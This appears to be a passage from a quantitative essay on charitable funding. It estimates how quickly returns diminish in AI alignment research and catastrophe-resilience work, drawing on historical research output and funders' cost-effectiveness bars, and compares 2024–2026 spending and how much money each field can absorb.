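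For a donor with a few million dollars, the estimate based on doubling the field is therefore the better guide. Using Jones's slope for AGI safety and leaving the food side unchanged would multiply the foods' lead by more than a thousand, but that increase would mostly reflect misuse of his curve. Jones is cautious about his answer for whole societies, and told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

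## What records of research and grantmaking show

Denkenberger and colleagues chose a logarithmic curve and Jones chose a nearly straight one, but neither choice came from data on past results. Researchers can test such choices against two sets of records. One is historians' counts of what scientific fields have produced as they grew enormously over the decades. The other is the lowest cost-effectiveness that some grantmakers say they will accept, which they publish and change as their budgets change.

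### Steady discoveries from growing effort

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries came at a constant rate while the resources devoted to science grew exponentially. He concluded, as Cotton-Barratt recounts, that returns are logarithmic. If resources double every 15 years, for example, each doubling brings the same number of discoveries.

The same reasoning works for any exponent η. In a steadily growing field, this year's spending is a fixed share of S, the total spent so far. The marginal return is proportional to S^−η, so the number of results per year is proportional to S^(1−η). The table shows the predictions for a field whose resources grow tenfold.

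| η | Results per year after tenfold growth, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0.375 | 4.2 times as many |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many |
| 0.8 | 1.6 times as many |
| 1 | The same number |
| 1.5 | About a third as many |

Turned round, the formula gives an exponent for any record:

η = 1 − ln(growth in results per year) ÷ ln(growth in resources)

Moderate noise in the results changes η only modestly. If results per year rose by half while effort grew tenfold, η would be 0.82, and if they fell by a third, it would be 1.18. The choice of measure for effort also matters little. When results per year are constant, η is 1 whether effort is measured in dollars or people, as long as it grew.

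Cotton-Barratt also cites new medicines. The number of newly approved drugs in the United States has risen roughly linearly with time, although companies and governments have spent exponentially more on finding them, which implies an η of about 1. He admits that the easy discoveries running out may not be the whole explanation, since stricter approval rules would produce the same pattern. Counting approvals also gives equal weight to a drug that saves a million lives and one that slightly improves on an existing treatment.

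A record like this can't show by itself that money caused the discoveries. If drug trials take a certain number of years, approvals might arrive at a steady rate regardless of spending. Plotting the same approvals against annual budgets would suggest that ten times the money buys nothing extra. Cotton-Barratt's explanation is that earlier work solved the easier problems, so today's larger budget goes to harder ones. The approval data fit his explanation and the pessimistic one, that spending has no effect, equally well, but the two imply different results from spending an extra dollar now.

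One reason to prefer Cotton-Barratt's explanation is that he derived the logarithmic curve from theory before he knew of Rescher's work, so the data tested a prediction. But he then looked for more cases that seemed to fit, and asked readers to send him cases that didn't. Cases collected this way will include too many successes. Rescher offered yet another explanation, based on the limits of scientific instruments, which Cotton-Barratt thinks applies only in fairly restricted domains. It would cover little of alignment research.

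### What counts as a result

The implied exponent depends heavily on what the historian counts. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) compared the number of people working in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the number of first-rate contributors. In the disciplines' early phases, the number of first-rate contributors seemed to grow with the square root of the total. Once the disciplines had matured, it grew roughly with the logarithm of the total.

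A square-root law gives an η of 0.5, consistent with Cotton-Barratt's expectation that returns hold up better in a young field than the logarithmic rule implies. Alignment research is young, and so is the research part of resilience, such as designing emergency food production. For those, an η of 0.5 may be a better guess than 1. In the invented example with a tenfold difference in weight, the two fields came out equal at an η of 0.5.

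But Wagner-Döbler also found that the relation between effort and first-rate contributors fluctuated a lot, which he took as a sign that science moves in cycles. Ten or twenty years of data could therefore cover a single upswing, which would be too little to measure η well.

When Wagner-Döbler counted the new formulas, theorems and axioms that the same mathematicians produced, he found constant or even increasing returns, which he called scientific "mass production". So nineteenth-century mathematics had an η of 0 or less by this measure and about 1 by the other. Counting alignment papers per researcher is close to counting theorems, and would probably show that returns barely diminish. Counting only the work that changes how people train models would probably show returns diminishing faster. But people would disagree about which work to count, and Cotton-Barratt already doubts that a count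 of distinguished contributors measures progress well.

Results also differ in how they combine. Manufacturers usually find that each doubling of production cuts the cost of a product by a roughly fixed percentage. Cotton-Barratt shows that logarithmic returns would produce this pattern if breakthroughs multiply, so that two improvements that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. He puts the steady improvement of computer chips in this category. On his account, the same process makes new drugs ever more expensive to find and chips exponentially cheaper, because breakthroughs turn into benefits differently in the two fields.

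Suppose that each doubling in the number of factories growing edible bacteria cut the cost of the next factory by 20%. Each doubling of total spending would then let the next dollar build about 39% more capacity, and the marginal return would rise until everybody had enough food. Buying respirators would lower their cost much less, because a single program would be a small customer of a large industry.

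In alignment, returns could instead diminish faster when measured in harm prevented than in breakthroughs. If every breakthrough removes the same share of the remaining risk, each one prevents less harm than the last. If each doubling of the field's total spending cut the remaining risk by 10%, η would be 1.15. If each doubling halved it, η would be 2.

*Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) used survey data on German research groups in three fields and found increasing returns to size for some groups and at least constant returns for the others. Some of the groups would do better if they grew, and more specialisation would raise the output of the whole system. These results are compatible with Rescher's finding, since returns can rise within a single organisation while they fall across its field. For a donor, they support larger grants to fewer teams but have little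 bearing on which field to fund.

### Reading η from a funding bar

A grantmaker's funding bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will still make a grant. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, describe how Open Philanthropy would set one if it knew everything. It would rank every possible grant for the next 50 years and use the last one it could afford as the bar. The bar is then the marginal return, and if it falls from b₁ to b₂ as funding grows from M₁ to M₂,

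η = ln(b₁ ÷ b₂) ÷ ln(M₂ ÷ M₁)

This works only if the list of possible grants stays the same, M includes money from everyone who funds that list, and the grantmaker keeps measuring cost-effectiveness in the same way. These conditions rarely all hold in practice.

Berger and Favaloro also use hypothetical figures to illustrate why returns diminish at different rates. A bednet charity's first $10 million might be worth 1,100 units per dollar and its next $10 million 1,000, because it can move on to a place with slightly less malaria. For a charity researching malaria treatments, the value might fall from 2,000 units per dollar to 500, because few suitable researchers are looking for jobs. If both charities start from zero spending, η is 0.07 for bednets and 0.68 for research. If the research charity had already spent $10 million before receiving either sum, its η would be about 2.5. Estimates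 from real figures would be just as sensitive to the baseline.

Open Philanthropy's η of 0.375 for GiveWell's grants dates from 2021. At the time, GiveWell expected to find about $400 million of grants at least eight times as cost-effective as giving cash to very poor people. Open Philanthropy thought this was roughly the amount to expect if GiveWell had searched as thoroughly for grants at eight times cash as it had at ten. At that η, lowering the bar from ten times cash to eight lets a funder place 1.8 times as much money, so $400 million at the lower bar corresponds to about $220 million at the higher one.

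The list soon changed, and by July 2022 GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million of grants at eight times cash, compared with the $430 million Open Philanthropy had expected. On the 0.375 curve, a funder would have to lower its bar by 12% to place that much more money, but GiveWell had found more good grants instead. Open Philanthropy's own spending decisions don't give a clean figure either. *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger, 2021) announced a threefold increase in support, from $100 million to $300 million, and a bar about 20% lower. That implies an η of 0.2, or 0.32 using Open Philanthropy's estimate that expected funding from all donors had doubled. But GiveWell planned to carry about $110 million over to the next year because it expected to find better grants by then, so that money wasn't being spent at the lower bar.

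### The lower bars of 2026

Early in 2026, GiveWell cut its funding bar from eight times its benchmark to six. It had granted $418 million in 2025, and according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), its 2026 total will probably approach or exceed $1 billion. Whether this shows diminishing returns depends on which amounts one compares.

| Money before and after | Implied η |
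|---|---|
| $418 million in 2025, about $1,000 million expected for 2026 | 0.33 |
| $418 million in 2025, at least $500 million, GiveWell's earlier goal for 2026 | 1.6 |
| 2026 grants without the lower bar (about $910 million) and with it (about $1,000 million) | 3 |

The first row is close to Open Philanthropy's 0.375. But GiveWell's research team grew from 38 people to 79 in two years, and some of them look for grants in areas where GiveWell had never worked. Cuts in foreign aid also left urgent gaps, and GiveWell made about $50 million in grants to fill them in the first half of 2026. Both changes lengthened the list, so returns appear to fall more slowly than they would on a fixed list.

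The second row uses the goal GiveWell had set before Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) increased its commitment to $1 billion. If GiveWell chose its new bar with about $500 million in mind, the larger total is the wrong figure to use. The third row comes from GiveWell's estimate that the lower bar will add about $90 million in grants this year. It compares the same list in the same year, so it avoids the problem of new discoveries. However, staff have had only months to look for projects worth between six and eight times the benchmark, and would surely find more with time. The η for a lasting change in funding is probably well below 3 and somewhat above 0.33, a range that includes both the logarithmic curve and a much gentler one.

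The bar is also uncertain. GiveWell (2026) calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough". The first row would give an η of 0.15 if the last grant made in 2026 were really worth seven times the benchmark, and 0.54 if it were worth five times. Devex's *3 ways evidence-minded donors can prioritize their giving* describes an earlier cut in the bar from eight times cash to five, which GiveWell had reversed by the time of the 2026 change.

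Coefficient Giving measures its bar for global health and wellbeing grants in units of the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Date | Bar | Main reasons given for the level |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | About 1,000 | More money expected, partly offset by better grants |
| July 2022 | 1,100 to 1,200 | Assets down 40%, better grants found |
| October 2023 | About 2,100 | Assets down a third since the end of 2021, money moved elsewhere, better grants found |
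| December 2025 | About 2,000 | Assets up by half since 2023, offset by better grants |
| July 2026 | About 1,000 | Much more money expected in future |

Assets fell by a third and then rose by half, returning by the end of 2025 to roughly their level at the end of 2021. If the curve had stayed fixed, the bar would have returned to about 1,000, but it was still twice that. Computed from assets alone, η would be 1.8 for the fall and 0.12 for the rise.

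Berger and Oehlsen attributed part of the rise in 2023 to the many strong grants Open Philanthropy had found in new programs, such as air quality in South Asia and policy on foreign aid. Another part of their explanation was that Open Philanthropy was reconsidering how much to give to global catastrophic risks instead of global health. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) again credited new areas, including lead exposure, with keeping the bar from falling further. For this funder, finding new areas has mattered at least as much as diminishing returns in existing ones.

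The halving of the bar in 2026 is no easier to interpret. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes it mainly to money that Good Ventures, its largest funder, and other donors may give in later years. Halving the bar would make sense if expected funding had doubled under logarithmic returns, or grown more than sixfold at an η of 0.375. Outsiders can't tell how much expected funding grew, because it depends on assets that could lose much of their value. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), the surge is a one-off, and future funding is as likely to be far larger than expected as to be low or zero. Apart from the returns curve, Coefficient Giving also has reason to spend faster because it thinks advanced AI could make the world much richer, which would reduce the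 need for this kind of giving later.

### How steep the curve looks to one funder

Coefficient Giving thinks GiveWell's returns fall more slowly than its own, for two reasons that also apply to AI. GiveWell mostly funds health goods rather than research, and its many other donors, who gave it $307 million in 2024, fund its best grants whatever Coefficient Giving does.

Other donors' spending would affect how quickly a funder's returns fall even if the underlying curves were identical. With an η of 0.375 in both cases, another $100 million lowers the marginal return by 10% where other donors already give $307 million, and by 49% where they give $20 million. So if a large funder sees returns fall steeply in a field that it mostly pays for itself, that isn't evidence that the field has a high η. A small donor joining the same field would see hardly any decline from its own giving.

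Grants for research and policy are also much harder to score than grants for bednets. In 2025, researchers from Coefficient Giving and GiveWell assessed samples of each other's grants. For GiveWell's grants, Coefficient Giving's estimates were on average 11% higher than GiveWell's. For Coefficient Giving's grants, which include more research and policy, the two organizations' estimates differed by a factor of about three, up from 1.27 in a similar exercise in 2022. That gap is larger than the drop in Coefficient Giving's funding bar in 2026. Alignment research is more like research and policy grants than bednet grants, so a funding bar for alignment would be an even weaker guide to the curve of diminishing returns.

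Coefficient Giving's default assumption of logarithmic returns in other grantmaking draws on Cotton-Barratt's theoretical model, so it isn't independent evidence that returns are logarithmic.

### Alignment research

Open Philanthropy's grants for global catastrophic risks are a closer comparison because they include both AI safety and biosecurity. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that Open Philanthropy was keeping its recently raised bar for these grants while planning to roughly double the spending over the next few years. It could do both only if the supply of good grants grew about as fast, and it made the plan conditional on finding enough of them. The plan is mild evidence that a funder with close knowledge of both fields expected new opportunities to offset diminishing returns for a while.

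Its grantmakers thought returns fell faster within individual projects. When they ranked their grants aimed at the long-term future, they sometimes scored parts of one grant separately, since the first $1 million might be worth much more than the next $1 million. They made these judgements about single organisations, before the work took place. Returns can fall more slowly across a field than within any of its projects, because funders can start new projects when existing ones can't use more money well.

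A historian could in principle run Rescher's test on alignment research. If the field's resources grew by 25% a year, they would increase about ninefold in ten years. Under logarithmic returns, the number of first-rate results per year would stay the same, while with an η of 0.5 it would roughly triple. That difference would be visible even in messy data, but the historian would need to keep the definition of "first-rate" fixed for the decade and measure effort in something other than headcount, since AI agents already do some of the work. A field that suddenly gained cheap automated labour could also produce many more results even if its problems stayed just as hard.

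Donors would have to convert even a perfect count into an estimate of reduced risk. Most of what researchers can count today is repairs to failures they know how to measure in current models. Donors care whether fifty such repairs make a much more capable system any safer, and no count of repairs could settle that.

### Preparedness

For preparedness, the useful records show the benefit of each successive step, such as each extra foot of a town's flood wall. Published averages for whole disaster-mitigation projects aren't enough on their own to estimate η, because an average return doesn't show the marginal return.

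Engineers can estimate flood damage at each height because floods happen often. There has never been a full-scale nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so even a step-by-step estimate for a global catastrophe would depend on a model of the disaster. Using GiveWell's 0.375 for stockpiles would at least base the estimate on programs with a track record, although those programs protect children every year and a stockpile may never be used.

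Even without a record, a modeller can check whether a returns curve implies more good than solving the whole problem would do. Open Philanthropy did this for child deaths. At its 2021 bar, saving a child's life cost about $6,000 to $7,000, and about 5 million children under five died each year. If costs stayed that low, preventing all those deaths would take at most $35 billion a year. So there can't be much more than $3 billion a year of grants ten times as cost-effective as that bar, because that much would already do as much good as ending child mortality.

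The same check is informative for emergency foods. With the survey inputs in Denkenberger and colleagues' 2022 model, about $80 million prevents 30% of the expected loss from the disasters it covers. If returns followed an η of 0.375 from the first dollar, about $550 million would prevent all of it, and at an η of 0.5, about $890 million would. A nuclear war would also destroy ports, roads and governments, so spending that much on food research could not prevent the whole loss. Either returns diminish faster than those curves imply or the 30% is too optimistic. The logarithmic curve passes the check easily, since on that curve preventing the whole loss would take more than $2 trillion. It could still be wrong for small budgets, where a donor has to choose, because a program's returns could diminish slowly for its first $100 million and then fall quickly as it reaches the limits of what food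 research can do.

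## How much each field spends

The invented example had a hundred times as much spending on alignment research as on resilience. In 2025, actual spending on alignment was either about 16 times spending on resilience or about one twenty-third of it, depending on which activities belong to each field. Philanthropic grants are fairly easy to add up, but AI companies' internal safety work and governments' preparedness programs are both large and hard to classify.

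### Philanthropy for AI safety

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor. According to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

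Figures for most other funders come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the funding platform Manifund last updated on November 1. Table amounts are in millions of dollars, and a dash marks a year without a figure.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | under 30 | 60 | 200 |
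| Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn | 41 | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | – | 30 | up to 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | 100 |
| Seven smaller funders | – | 32 | 138 |
| Total | – | about 510 | about 1,600 |

Most entries for 2026 are plans. Longview's $200 million, for example, comes from hiring material it has since taken down. It now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

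Several rows also include money for other causes. Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its interests, including animal welfare. Astralis mostly supports AI governance and safety capacity in Europe and Asia, so little of its money pays for alignment research. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted 89 Survival and Flourishing Fund grantees by hand, based on their websites, and attributed about $29 million of the $34 million to AI.

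The table leaves out the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million (roughly $35 million) at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Two of the seven smaller funders also back it, so adding it would count some money twice.

### Why estimates for the same year differ

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts its funding model from an estimate of $220 million for "strict" AI safety, less than half the $510 million total for 2025. Coefficient Giving alone committed more than $220 million, so the strict definition must exclude much of its security and field-building work.

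Coefficient Giving also reports giving by its technical AI safety team alone, which rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025 (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). If all of that money falls within the wider category, technical safety was 27% of that category in 2024 and 45% in 2025. Using the wider 2025 figure of $351 million as the baseline for alignment research would therefore count more than twice what this funder gave to the relevant work.

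Other estimates use much wider definitions. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in 2024, two to three times PierreChuzeville's figure for 2025, even though every major funder in the table except the Survival and Flourishing Fund was growing fast.

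In a model with logarithmic returns, using $220 million instead of $510 million as current spending makes the next alignment dollar 2.3 times as valuable. The $220 million figure suits a benefit weight that covers only alignment research, while the $510 million figure suits one that also credits AI policy, security and training programs.

### Commitments and double counting

Grant totals measure what funders promised in a year, which may be much more than their grantees spent. Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2026 include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep misbehaving AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. These grants add more than $138 million to the 2026 total but only about $58 million to a year's spending. An annual baseline should therefore count only the $58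 million, though the full commitments belong in the expected total.

Public databases, by contrast, undercount spending. By mid-October, Coefficient Giving's main AI fund listed 75 grants for 2026 worth $240.6 million, less than the organisation had committed in August alone. The list omitted Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) compiles grants from several effective altruism funders, and a reader told Jacco that Coefficient Giving's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 grants for global catastrophic risks. Adding up public grants would therefore make both fields look more neglected than they are, and could distort the ratio between them if the gaps are larger for one field.

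Even funders' own totals change quickly. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because new organisations take time to build. Six months later, that giving was on course to nearly triple.

Counting the same money twice when it passes through several funders is a smaller problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round includes $29 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation Good Ventures is also Coefficient Giving's main funder. Moskovitz is also giving about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving and will make about $11 million in grants. Even if Coefficient Giving's billion already includes all of this, the overlap, including some smaller cases, is about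 $50 million, or 3% of the 2026 total.

Grant recommendations could cause more double counting than transfers do. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving expects to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures into AI in 2026, plus more from dozens of other funders that it advises. When one of those funders makes a grant that Coefficient Giving recommended, both may report it. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025 across all its causes, but it is unclear how much of that appears in other rows of the table. Adding up what recipients received would avoid the problem, but Jacco found that data much harder to get.

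Some recommended money is also never paid out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says the funder may not complete every recommended grant, and the total for the 2026 main round fell by about $1.4 million within two weeks of publication.

The best source for total spending to date is Trace, Manifund's database of grants. *Announcing Trace* put AI safety funding at $2.8 billion in August 2026, and by November 1 the total had reached $3.5 billion, though some of that increase may be old grants that Manifund had only just added. Manifund also warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some funders' totals are guesses. Still, if the plans for 2026 hold, one year's commitments will equal nearly half of everything in the database. Alignment funding is therefore growing faster than in the example with 25% annual growth, where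 the total to date was five times the annual budget. The actual total is closer to twice the annual budget, so the choice between those two baselines matters less for alignment than it did in the example.

### What AI companies spend

AI companies publish little about the cost of their safety work. Zaremba, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience program, writes that the companies invest "substantial resources" in safety but gives no figure. In 2023 the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British start-up Conjecture probably had 25 to 95 people in total. At $300,000 to $600,000 per person, the teams would have cost about $32 million a year, not counting heavy use of computing power.

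Pay and teams have grown since. Coefficient Giving's chief executive writes that safety staff at the big companies can now earn millions of dollars a year. If each person costs a company $2 million a year, about 255 safety staff across all the companies would match the $510 million of philanthropy in 2025, and 800 would match the $1.6 billion planned for 2026. Including computing costs would lower both numbers. Company spending quite likely exceeded philanthropy in 2025, but it is less certain that it will in 2026.

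Not all company safety spending goes to alignment research. Safety staff may also block requests for weapons, investigate abuse or prepare reports for regulators. Work that a company keeps secret also counts for less in the field's baseline.

Companies also give directly to outside researchers. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power it valued at $250 million over five years to research in the UK on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025, but Nvidia presumably valued the computing power at or near the market price, and providing it may cost the company much less.

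Headcounts can be used to check the spending figures. In their 2022 model, Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that 500 people would be working on AGI safety when risky systems arrived. MATS, a training program that Coefficient Giving funds, now takes around 100 people in each of several cohorts a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. With two cohorts a year, MATS alone would supply 500 people in about three years. The assumption of 500 therefore looks low, although some MATS alumni work on policy. A higher number would make the next AGI safety dollar less valuable in that model.

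Far fewer people choose grants. Manifund estimates that the funders on its list, including the OpenAI Foundation, have about 140 full-time-equivalent staff working on AI safety, 75 of them at Coefficient Giving.

### Money for resilience

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and the 2026 total had passed $150 million by early September. At that pace they would reach about $220 million for the year. They support protective equipment, changes that make buildings and infrastructure safer against germs, detection that works for any pathogen, and rapid development of medical countermeasures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added about $2.6 million for biosecurity in 2025.

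Catastrophes other than AI and pandemics receive very little. The same fund gave about $160,000 to work on them in 2025, although it used to support more work on nuclear war and all-hazards resilience. A reader of Jacco's post writes that ALLFED, a resilient-food nonprofit, had to "massively downsize". Philanthropic spending on resilient food is probably no more than a few million dollars a year. If it is $2 million, the strict figure for AI safety philanthropy is 110 times as large, so the hundredfold gap in the invented example is realistic for food. The gap for biosecurity is only about threefold. A donor who uses one baseline for all "resilience" work will overstate how neglected biosecurity is, understate how neglected food is, or both.

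The OpenAI Foundation could change these totals. In June 2026 Zaremba wrote that the foundation was completing more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience. Manifund guesses that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. But as of November 1 the foundation hadn't published a list of the grants it described in June, and had named only three people on the AI resilience team. SecureBio's $17.2 million for pathogen detection is one of the few grants whose purpose and size are known.

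OpenAI, the company, has promised $1 billion for cyberdefence, more than all the philanthropic resilience money combined. According to The Straits Times, the support will consist of AI tools, training and technical help, and OpenAI plans to extend it abroad later. OpenAI can choose the price at which it counts its own products, so the promise may be worth much less than $1 billion in cash.

Governments spend far more than any of these donors. For the 2024 fiscal year, the US Congress appropriated about $1 billion for the Strategic National Stockpile, which holds medicines and protective equipment. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies, received about $1 billion. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian federal networks and helps protect critical infrastructure, received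 nearly $3 billion. Together the three received about $5 billion, ten times as much as AI safety philanthropy in 2025. This total excludes every other country, the armed forces and all spending on floods and storms.

Little of this money goes to the problems resilience donors have in mind. Stockpiled treatments for anthrax and smallpox would do nothing against a newly engineered virus, and most cyberdefence work deals with everyday criminals. But some of the spending overlaps closely with donors' plans. A respirator in a government warehouse protects a nurse as well as one a foundation bought, so a donor who wants to stockpile respirators has to count those the government already holds.

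### Programs that cover both fields

AI model safety is one of the four areas of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience program, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $130 million goes to each field until the foundation publishes the grants. The split greatly affects the ratio of AI safety to biosecurity funding. Coefficient Giving's expected funding for 2026 is $1,000 million for AI safety and $220 million for biosecurity, and the foundation's money can be added to these figures in three ways.

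| How the $130 million divides | AI safety ÷ resilience |
|---|---|
| All to AI safety | 5.1 |
| Equally among the four areas | 3.6 |
| All to resilience | 2.9 |

In the middle row, the quarter for work on AI's effects on young people counts towards neither field.

Individual grants can be just as hard to classify. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects that the forum, an industry body, supports from a single fund. One project builds monitors that detect when AI agents are scheming, which is alignment research or very close to it. Another uses AI to detect dangerous proteins that imitate natural ones, which is biodefence. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants have also paid for tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for software that proves AI-written code is correct. Those proofs would protect a hospital's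 computers from both human and AI attackers.

A workable rule is to count work as alignment research if it changes a model's goals or behaviour, or shows what those goals are, and as resilience if it would still protect people when someone else's badly behaved model caused the harm. Tests for dangerous knowledge fit neither category well because they measure what a model can do rather than what it aims to do, so a careful modeller would exclude them from both baselines.

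### The ratio under narrow and broad definitions

Under a narrow definition, alignment spending in 2025 was the $220 million of strict AI safety philanthropy. A broad definition adds the rest of the $510 million and an illustrative $600 million of company spending, enough for 300 safety staff at $2 million each. Narrowly defined resilience spending was about $70 million, made up of biosecurity grants from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a guess of $2 million for food and other catastrophes. A broad definition adds the three US government programs at their 2024 budgets.

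| Alignment spending ÷ resilience spending, 2025 | Narrow resilience, $70 million | Broad resilience, $5,070 million |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow alignment, $220 million | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| Broad alignment, $1,110 million | 16 | 0.2 |

The largest ratio is more than 350 times the smallest. This difference carries over in full to the comparison of marginal returns at η = 1, but shrinks to about ninefold at η = 0.375. The two extreme ratios are the least defensible, because each combines a narrow definition of one field with a broad definition of the other. The ratio of 3.1 suits a donor choosing between the kinds of organisation these funders already support. The ratio of 0.2 makes sense only if the benefit weight for resilience also includes all the ordinary infections and cyberattacks that government programs prevent.

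How far the ratio has moved since 2022 also depends on the definition. Open Philanthropy's public grants that year included about $73 million for AI safety. Jacco's quick analysis of the same funder's grants found that money for other long-term risks had stayed about the same for roughly five years. If its biosecurity giving in 2022 was close to the $30 million of 2024, this funder's ratio of AI safety to biosecurity grants was about 2.4 in 2022. The ratio rose to 5.6 in 2024, fell to 5.4 in 2025, and will be about 4.5 in 2026 if biosecurity grants continue at their present pace. It therefore roughly doubled, and all of the rise came before the recent surge in giving, in which both fields grew at least fivefold. The 2022 ratio is uncertain because its biosecurity figure is assumed and the AI safety grants may not match Coefficient Giving's current category.

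The ratio has risen faster when government budgets are included. Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the short-lived FTX Future Fund together gave about $110 million to AI safety in 2022, and the wider group of funders gave $510 million in 2025. If government preparedness budgets stayed near $5 billion throughout, the ratio grew nearly fivefold, from about 0.02 to 0.1, excluding company spending in both years.

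The figures for 2026 depend heavily on OpenAI's cyberdefence promise. If the company delivered the full $1 billion that year, counted at the value OpenAI gives it, the ratio of Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments to resilience spending would fall from 4.5 to 0.8. If it spread delivery over five years, the ratio would be about 2.4, its 2022 level.

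## Limits on how much money the fields can absorb

A field has only so many competent people in a given year. Once they are all busy, extra money mostly raises salaries or pays for work that nobody has time to supervise. A logarithmic returns curve has no such limit, so whether alignment research can use the larger sums now on offer is a separate question from how fast its returns diminish.

### Adding a limit to the curve

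The simplest way to model a capacity limit is to keep the isoelastic curve up to a yearly amount C and cut the return sharply above it:

marginal return = w ÷ S^η, while this year's spending S is below C

marginal return = f × w ÷ S^η, once S is above C

Here f is the share of its usual value that a surplus dollar keeps. If f is 1, there is no limit, and if f is 0, surplus money achieves nothing. The limit C grows over time. If training and new organisations expand the field by a fraction g each year, next year's limit will be C × (1 + g).

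A limit on how much money a field can absorb can change where the next dollar does the most good. In the invented example, alignment research had ten times the weight of resilience, and the two fields spent $1,000 million and $10 million a year. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar did ten times as much good in resilience. Suppose that everyone qualified to work on resilience already has funding, so the field's limit is $10 million, and that dollars above the limit keep a fraction f = 5% of their value. If alignment is still below its own limit, the next dollar does twice as much good there as in resilience, and alignment stays ahead for any f below 10%.

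If resilience can still absorb some money, the limit changes which field is the better choice only for large grants. Suppose the field can use $15 million this year. The first $5 million of new money still does much more good in resilience. But a $90 million grant, which did 2.7 times as much good in resilience as in alignment when there was no limit, now does 1.7 times as much good in alignment as in resilience. The best split is $5 million for resilience and $85 million for alignment, which does 42% more good than giving alignment everything.

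The donor could also wait. If the limit grows by 50% a year and other donors keep giving $10 million, resilience programs can absorb another $5 million this year, $12.5 million next year, and about $24 million and $41 million in the two years after that. The donor would finish spending the $90 million early in the fifth year. For a patient donor the limit mostly causes a delay, but if the donor expects a catastrophe within three years, more than half of the grant would come too late.

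### Researchers and mentors

Coefficient Giving writes that AI safety and biosecurity have too few people to work on all their promising projects. New researchers mostly learn from experienced ones, so the number of mentors limits how fast a field can grow.

If one researcher in five is a mentor, each mentor trains three people a year, and 80% of trainees stay in the field (roughly the rate at MATS), the field grows by 48% a year. If trainees need two years of experience before they can mentor anyone, growth falls to 29% a year. After seven years, the field is nearly sixteen times its original size without this delay and six times with it. Both figures assume that nobody later leaves.

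Funders can also recruit people already trained in other fields. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder decided 12 days after the first conversation. If mathematicians' skills transfer well, recruiting them is much faster than training beginners, but it is too early to know.

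Higher pay attracts people too, and Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for it. But raising pay can increase a field's spending much faster than its output. Suppose a field has 500 researchers who each earn $300,000. If doubling everyone's pay attracts 30% more researchers, the annual cost rises from $150 million to $390 million, or an extra $1.6 million for each of the 150 newcomers. Some of them will come from safety teams at AI companies, so total alignment work rises by less than 150 people's worth. An organisation's ability to spend twice as much is therefore weak evidence that it can do twice as much work.

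### Organisations and managers

Growing organisations need time to hire people and make plans. Coefficient Giving cites this as a reason why money received today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. Epoch AI, for example, is roughly tripling its capacity. If its staff grows in proportion, about two-thirds of them will be new.

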